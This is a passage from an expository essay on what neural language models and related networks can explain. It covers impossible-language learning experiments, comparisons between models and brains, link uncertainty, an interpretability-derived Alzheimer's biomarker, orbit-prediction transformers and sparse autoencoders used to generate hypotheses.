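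Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by altering English text and training GPT-2 small from scratch on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed scheme, and others reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest version placed a marker for the verb's number four words after the verb instead of directly after it. With P as the plural marker, the control version had "They clean P his very messy books" and the altered version had "They clean his very messy books P".

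They measured learning by perplexity on new sentences:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences, while reversed sentences came much closer to the control. Moving the marker made little difference to overall perplexity, but models predicted the marker itself better when it directly followed the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models have a bias towards information locality, meaning they learn more easily when words that help predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

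Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied six alterations to nine languages and found no such preference. The natural version was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, which is close to chance. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder, but reversing whole sentences and exchanging the first and third words each made only two harder. Russian and Italian were harder for the models than every altered version of the other languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) is more favourable to the models because it found natural languages easier overall, but there too Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

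Information locality explains some of this pattern. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, and exchanging two words near the start disturbs little else. Ziv and colleagues also trained one model per data set, whereas Kallini and colleagues trained five. Most of the learning curves Ziv and colleagues compared nearly coincided, and a single run may not reliably show which of two such curves is lower. They also divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, but they reasonably object that a claim about human language shouldn't depend on such details.

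Some simple mathematics also limits what perplexity can show. The probability of a two-word sentence is the same whichever word one predicts first:

P(she sleeps) = P(she) × P(sleeps | she) = P(sleeps) × P(she | sleeps)

The same holds for longer sentences and for any fixed, reversible reordering. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on English and on reversed English. Any gap reflects the learner's biases and limits, which researchers want to measure, but the gap should shrink as models improve. Random shuffling is different because it adds uncertainty that no learner can remove.

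*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the Qwen2.5 models. As the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the extra perplexity from a fixed shuffle fell from 21.8 to 17.0 per cent, while that from random shuffling rose from 33.6 to 39.3 per cent. But these models had learned natural languages before they were given the altered ones, so the results provide little evidence about which languages are easier to learn from scratch.

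Models would still bear on the poverty of the stimulus even if they had no preference for natural languages. A learner that acquires English and reversed English equally well apparently lacks the constraints that nativists consider necessary, so its success with English is a better counterexample to their claim. But it would also be a worse candidate for a how-actually explanation of human language learning, since something presumably steers people towards some languages and away from others.

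The evidence about people is also weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), the human evidence is mainly that the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose refining model architectures step by step until they better separate possible from impossible languages. They would then ask whether people share the biases that produced the improvement.

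### What a how-actually explanation needs

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed two conditions for a network to explain what happens in a brain. They allowed a model to leave out physical detail by relaxing Kaplan and Craver's requirement that its variables correspond to real components.

The first condition is that the network takes in the same type of input as the brain, performs the relevant task, and broadly predicts behaviour. The second concerns its internals. No two brains match neuron for neuron, so researchers need some translation even to compare one person with another. Suppose they can predict activity in brain B from weighted sums of activity in brain A:

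activity in B ≈ W × (activity in A)

Here W is a table of weights. The second condition requires the same kind of translation, in this case a linear one, to also connect the network with a brain. This gives researchers a principled reason to restrict the translation, which they lacked when choosing an alignment map for causal abstraction. However, the condition compares patterns of activity, not the effects of interventions, so two systems could meet it while using that activity differently.

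Cao and Yamins's example is a network that recognises objects in photographs. It takes in the same images as people and monkeys and makes similar mistakes. Its early layers best predict activity in the first visual area of the cortex, its middle layers in an intermediate area, and its late layers in an area that responds to whole objects.

Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that language models don't yet meet either condition. On the first condition, models match people well on many grammatical judgements but less well on reading. In 2024 Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues found that surprisal systematically underestimates how much readers struggle with syntactically ambiguous sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". According to one entry in BabyLM's first round, models that scored better on the challenge's tests were no better at predicting human reading data.

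Some evidence suggests that models and children learn in a similar order. Linnea Evanson and colleagues compared 48 copies of GPT-2, which they trained themselves, with 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. Both mastered simple sentences, questions with words like "what", and relative clauses in the same order. But three items have only six possible orders, so the match could easily be a coincidence. The models also relied more on shortcuts for the most complex structures.

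For the second condition, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or hear sentences, run a model on the same sentences, and fit a linear map from the model's activations to the recordings. Then they test the map on new sentences. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with many models, using brain scans and electrodes placed on the brain. Transformers predicted a substantial share of the variation that was predictable given the noise in the recordings, and even untrained transformers predicted some of it.

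Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the brain scans in 2024 and found that simple variables such as sentence length and word position accounted for much of this success, while the models' representations of syntax in context added little. The problem is similar to a probe detecting a property that the model never uses. If brain activity changes as a sentence goes on, any system whose activations also change with word position will predict part of it, whether or not it handles grammar as people do. The success of untrained transformers fits this interpretation, since they have learned no grammar but still process words differently depending on their position.

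Vision researchers also know roughly in what order areas of the visual cortex process an image, so they can check whether a network's layers line up with those areas. Language researchers have no agreed sequence of stages, which makes it hard to say what a good match between a language model and the brain would look like. A 2016 survey of language neuroscientists found no agreed definition even of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two most famous language regions.

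### Marr's levels and two aliens

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. The network that adds on a clock uses cosines and sines at the algorithmic level and computer chips at the implementation level. A person who counts round the dial matches the network only at the computational level.

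Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. Philip Resnik mentions the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A program can work forwards from the first two numbers, or compute each number by recomputing the two before it from scratch. Both methods give 6,765 for the twentieth number, but the first needs 18 additions and the second needs 6,764.

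Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that language models explain human language at any of Marr's levels. At the implementation level, their designers gave up on imitating biology long ago. At the computational level, Resnik doubts that one elegant principle covers all of language, because evolution adds new abilities to old machinery instead of redesigning it. Even if a model computed the right thing, researchers would still have to connect that computation to processes a brain could carry out in real time.

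Resnik's thought experiment concerns the algorithmic level. Two aliens, the product of billions of years of evolution separate from ours, arrive on Earth. Within a year they have absorbed nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists examine their brains freely. Resnik sees no reason to expect their brains to use the same mechanisms as human brains. He calls the inference from humanlike performance to humanlike mechanisms the "argument from amazingness".

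Supporters of the inference from a model's grammar to the human capacity for language appeal to convergence, the idea that systems solving the same hard problem end up with similar solutions. Resnik answers that sharks and dolphins hunt similar prey, but sharks find it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. He also thinks language consists of several distinct problems, which makes a common solution less likely. Medical researchers have stronger reasons for treating the animals they study as models of people. They study tumours in mice because mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with people, and influenza in ferrets because ferret lungs are similar to human lungs.

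Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence. They point to similarities between neural networks and the visual system, and to evidence that people process sounds, syntax and meaning together. They also extend the example by supposing that dolphin scientists studying how to catch prey had sharks whose brains they could easily examine. The scientists would learn which of their assumptions about hunting were wrong, even though sharks hunt differently.

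This is a good reason to study the sharks, and by analogy language models. But the dolphin scientists would then mostly learn how hunting is possible, which Resnik's objection doesn't rule out. To conclude that dolphins use the same mechanism, they would have to study dolphins. Resnik accepts language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is for a reader. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) similarly argue that such probabilities are not enough to explain how people predict what comes next.

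### What interpretability adds

A language model must use sentence structure to be a counterexample to the claim that learning such structure requires innate grammar. Behavioural tests show which sentences a model gets right, and learnability experiments show what training it needed to do so, but neither establishes how the model does it. Interpretability researchers can help test whether it uses sentence structure by intervening on its activations.

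Interpretability can also separate two claims that generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, usually make together. They hold that grammar consists of certain abstract structures, and that people are born with constraints that make those structures learnable. Finding the structures in a network without such constraints would support the first claim but weaken the case for the second. Futrell and Mahowald say they would regard such a finding as "a striking victory for generativism". The direction that affects several filler-gap constructions is a small piece of evidence of this kind, though its effects are less uniform than the theories predict.

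Kallini and colleagues' last experiment shows that internal evidence can change how we interpret a behavioural result. They compared models trained with the marker in its natural place, four tokens late, and four words late. In sentences with a singular subject, they replaced single activations with those from the plural version and checked whether the model now preferred the plural marker. In all three cases, it did when the replacement was made at the subject in roughly the first three layers, or at the last token before the marker in later layers. The models had learned the natural rule sooner, but they carried number information to the marker in much the same way under all three rules.

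A model can apparently adapt the mechanism it uses for a natural rule to an unnatural one, although the behavioural results alone could have suggested that it needs a different kind. This mechanism gives no obvious reason why people would find unnatural rules harder, if they do. However, the swaps don't show how the models count to four, and the difference between the rules may lie in the counting.

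Finally, interpretability can suggest mechanisms to look for in people. Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM used two units to store whether the subject was singular or plural, while other units tracked the latest noun and apparently caused errors by competing with those two. A similar competition might explain why people say "the key to the cabinets are". Researchers would then have to find out whether people retain the subject's number even when they choose the wrong verb, as the LSTM usually did.

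Only evidence from people can show whether they use the same mechanism as a model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term link uncertainty for a lack of evidence connecting what a model has learned to the phenomenon in the world. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, more than the model's opacity, prevents a network from giving us understanding. Other philosophers think we need to understand the model as well. Interpretability makes a model less opaque and specifies a mechanism to look for in people, but it does not reduce link uncertainty by itself.

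## From a model to the world its data describe

Link uncertainty affects anyone who studies a model's internals to learn about something other than the model. Scientists now do this with models that learn from DNA, proteins or planetary positions much as language models learn from words.

A model of ordinary text is less promising for this purpose. Tracing how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin reveals no new geography, because people had written those facts down before the model learned them. To learn something new about the world from such a model, we would have to find a pattern across many texts that their writers hadn't noticed. Even then, the pattern might be in what people write rather than in the things they write about. Models trained on measurements have a similar problem, because they can learn the peculiarities of the particular laboratories, instruments and patients that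 the measurements came from.

### Does it matter that a model is opaque?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that link uncertainty matters more than opacity. The first example is a hypothetical climate model that has to compute a factorial such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in several ways, and we can learn about the climate without knowing which one it uses. Nor do we need to follow each token in Schelling's model of segregated housing. For two decades, that model lacked evidence that real people move because of mild preferences about their neighbours, until researchers found limited evidence in the early 1990s.

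Sullivan then compares three neural networks and considers them equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the link is strong. Another, Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It did badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. If so, the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network guesses from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay or straight, and it picked out the gay man from a pair of men 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But many of the features it used came from grooming and photographic style,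 which have nothing to do with hormones.

This comparison is good evidence that links matter. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. The third case suggests that opacity does matter, since people could see how weak the network's link was only after learning something about which features the network used.

The factorial is also an unusually easy case because we know exactly what a factorial is, so any correct program will do. Nobody has a comparably short description of what a trained network computes. Sullivan accepts that we would learn little from a network if we knew only its inputs and outputs, but thinks we usually know enough from how engineers trained it and from methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. The apple that CLIP classified as a phone is a counterexample, because highlighting the label did not explain the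 error.

Understanding a model is not enough to explain the world its data describe. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan 2022) gives the example of a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It classified patients with asthma as low-risk. They were low-risk in the data, but only because of how hospitals were already treating them. A doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed treatment would put patients with asthma in danger.

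Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that link uncertainty is the wrong name for the problem, because a network trained on real data already has an empirical link to the world. Jensen calls the problem "mechanism uncertainty" because we don't know which causal mechanism explains the associations the network has found. This term fits the pneumonia network well, since the association with asthma was real and only the reason for it was missing. It fits less well when a network may have learned an accident of its data set, because then we also don't know whether the association holds elsewhere.

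### Two inferences

To learn about the world by opening a model, a researcher has to make two inferences:

activations → mechanism in the model → mechanism in the world

Probing, patching and causal abstraction test claims about a model, which may not hold for the world its data describe. Someone who examined the pneumonia network could correctly find that it lowers its estimate of risk when a patient has asthma, but it would still be false to conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

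Hu and colleagues explain that the step from a model to the world needs separate evidence because a network may make its predictions through a different process from the one that generated its data. They treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers should test independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model.

The second inference can also succeed when the first has failed. A researcher might wrongly think that a network relies on short fragments of DNA, but short fragments may still turn out to be a sign of disease.

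### A sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes an attempt to derive a testable claim about the disease from a model. Prima Mente built the model, called Pleiades, and Goodfire examined its internals. The report is the two companies' own account of their work.

Pleiades has 7 billion weights and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token stands for a DNA letter or for a methyl group, a chemical tag that cells attach to DNA and which affects which genes are active. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, and their lengths partly reflect how the cells they came from died. Prima Mente trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on the activations that Pleiades computes for such fragments. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

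To find out what the classifier relied on, Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used the slope of the classifier's output to estimate how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

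The researchers then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidate measures. They repeatedly resampled the training data, kept the 11 measures that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 per cent of the resamples, and used them to fit a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe. They tested this model on 25 people from a separate group, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

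The reported score is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people were patients, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and a score of 0.78 would mean that the patient got the higher value in about 122 of them.

| Measures used | Score on the separate group | 95 per cent confidence interval |
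|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

The separate group is the most valuable part of the design. If all 2,478 measures were useless, about 124 would still pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance, so success on the training data alone would mean little. Fragment length did better than chance on the new people, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it is a better marker than methylation.

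The evidence about the model is also incomplete. A slope estimates what a small change to a feature would do. Disabling the nine features to see whether the classifier fails would be a stronger test. But the logistic regression doesn't depend on the result of that test, because it uses fragment lengths measured directly from the blood samples.

The test supports using fragment length to predict the disease, but it doesn't show that fragment length causes it. Goodfire says that fragment length may track the disease itself or something that happens to go with it, such as how the data were collected. Even if the disease does shorten the fragments, their length would be useful for prediction without being part of why anyone becomes ill. Researchers would have to do experiments outside the model to establish a biological mechanism.

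It is also hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, and Goodfire drew on their work when choosing its measures, so someone might have tried fragment length for Alzheimer's without interpreting Pleiades. Goodfire claims only that interpretability helps to decide which hypotheses to test first. The table compares fragment length with older markers, but testing Goodfire's claim would require comparing interpretability with other ways of choosing hypotheses.

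### Orbits without Newton's law

The Alzheimer's researchers don't know the true mechanism, so they can't check whether Pleiades has learned it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the mechanism is known. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

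They then tested whether the model would use Newton's law of gravitation in a new task. The law gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict the strength of this force in 10,000 solar systems. Then they had a program search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

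The test is based on the idea that a learner with little data has to extrapolate, and does so in a way that reflects its assumptions. A model that had organised its predictions around forces should need few examples to predict forces. But the test measures the model's behaviour after further training and doesn't examine its activations. The result is good evidence that the model doesn't readily apply Newton's law to new tasks, but weaker evidence that nothing inside it corresponds to a force.

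Vafa and colleagues also retrained Othello models to output the whole board. The output boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. A network may therefore keep only as much of the board as it needs for its next prediction. The earlier probes, which recovered nearly every square from another network's activations, did not test how that network would use the information in a new task.

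Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the internals of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions, a model can hardly compute the distances that Newton's law requires.

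Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding a little noise to the inputs so that the models learned to cope with their own errors. They varied how many past positions a model could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model limited to two positions therefore has to work out something equivalent to the force, whereas one with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Probes found this difference:

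| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The formula also shows a weakness in the evidence for the Newtonian model. Rearranged, it becomes

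acceleration × Δt² ≈ next − 2 × current + previous

so a linear probe could read the direction and size of the acceleration along each axis from any activation that contained the two inputs and the prediction in linear form. The model needn't compute a force as a separate step. Altering the supposed force in the activations and checking whether the predicted planet veers off accordingly would be a better test.

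Both kinds of model learned from orbits that obey the same law, yet someone who examined their internals would get different accounts of planetary motion. As with Breiman's equally accurate equations, we can't infer the mechanism from a model just because it predicts well. Here the model that predicts better even gives the shallower account. But if nobody had known that planets move in ellipses, finding the parameters of an ellipse inside a network would still have been a discovery.

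The study gives less reason to think that interpretability could reveal unknown laws. Liu and colleagues tried a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires only two, and they probed for forces and ellipses because they knew about both. In a field without an established theory, researchers could vary the limit, but they would not know in advance which quantities to probe for or which model to trust.

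### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem because they produce candidate features that nobody specified beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is what autoencoders are good for. The disappointing results, including those that led Google DeepMind to give the method lower priority, came from tasks where researchers already knew the concept they wanted. In one study of 113 such tasks, including deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than those trained on the original activations. This is unsurprising, since the features retain less information than the activations.

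Their main example of discovering an unknown concept is a 2025 study in which Rajiv Movva and colleagues looked for what makes people engage with news headlines. It worked roughly like this:

1. Turn each headline into a list of numbers with a language model, and train a sparse autoencoder on these lists.
2. Select the features that best predict engagement.
3. Have a language model describe what the headlines that activate each feature have in common, for example "protests or actions of dissent".
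4. Label headlines directly for that concept, and check whether those that contain it receive more engagement.

The last step doesn't use the activations, so it can show when a feature's label is misleading. This procedure yielded more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, sorting the headlines by topic, or counting short word sequences. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

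These hypotheses are about readers. The language model only supplies a detailed description of the headlines, so it hardly matters how the model uses the features, and most worries about the first inference don't apply. The second inference still needs care, since headlines about protests may attract readers because a protest is already in the news. In that case, adding the word "protest" to another headline would not attract more readers. An editor could test this by writing two versions of a headline and showing each to a random half of readers.

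Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to images. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of a vision model, without labels, and checked whether the features matched categories that people had marked in a set of photographs, such as "person" or "toilet". For 26 per cent of the categories, some feature matched reasonably well. The figure was 8 per cent for two older ways of breaking data into components and 3 per cent for sorting image patches into clusters. With clustering, however, the patches that most strongly activated a feature belonged to a single category slightly more often than with the autoencoder.

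They also looked for traits that distinguish subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. With n₁ images of one subspecies and n₂ of the other, they ranked features by

selectivity = 2 × |U / (n₁n₂) − 0.5|

Here U is the number of pairs, one image from each subspecies, in which the first image activates the feature more strongly. U / (n₁n₂) is the same kind of score as in the Alzheimer's study, and selectivity runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Features that matched traits already used by experts ranked highly. This makes the method credible, but every trait was known beforehand, and Beattie and colleagues leave finding new ones to future work.

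### What a test needs

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability is "about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They report that sparse autoencoders have found features in protein models that match known binding sites and structural motifs. In models of single cells, however, attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. These models also predicted the effects of altering genes no better than simpler methods did. Posner and colleagues conclude that many models never learn the mechanisms, and that engineers should build a preference for reusable mechanisms into training instead of searching for them afterwards.

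The objection is correct that studying a model can't by itself establish a claim about anything else, but it is less persuasive as a reason not to study one. Scientists also get hypotheses from hunches and analogies, and judge them by testing them. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly argues that even an opaque network can lead scientists to justified breakthroughs as part of a wider process of discovery. But interpreting a large model takes much more work than having a hunch, so it is worth doing only if it produces better hypotheses than easier methods do.

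A convincing test therefore needs several things:

1. **A hypothesis that doesn't mention the model.** "People with Alzheimer's have more short DNA fragments in these regions" is a claim that any laboratory can check. A claim about a numbered feature of Pleiades is not.
2. **New data.** They must have played no part in training the model or choosing the hypothesis, and there must be enough of them. Twenty-five people are too few to rank two markers.
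3. **A comparison with simpler methods.** These should have the same data and as many attempts. Otherwise, a success may only show that the data contained something easy to find. The headline study made such a comparison.
4. **A check for accidents of data collection.** For the Alzheimer's marker, this could mean collecting blood at several clinics that handle patients' and healthy people's samples identically.
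5. **An intervention in the world, if the claim is causal.** Changing a feature inside Pleiades would reveal what the classifier depends on, but not what causes Alzheimer's.

The last requirement is much easier to meet in some fields than in others. An editor can randomise headlines in an afternoon, but biologists can't simply change the length of the DNA fragments in a person's blood. They would first need a hypothesis about what shortens the fragments, and then a way to alter that process in cells or animals.
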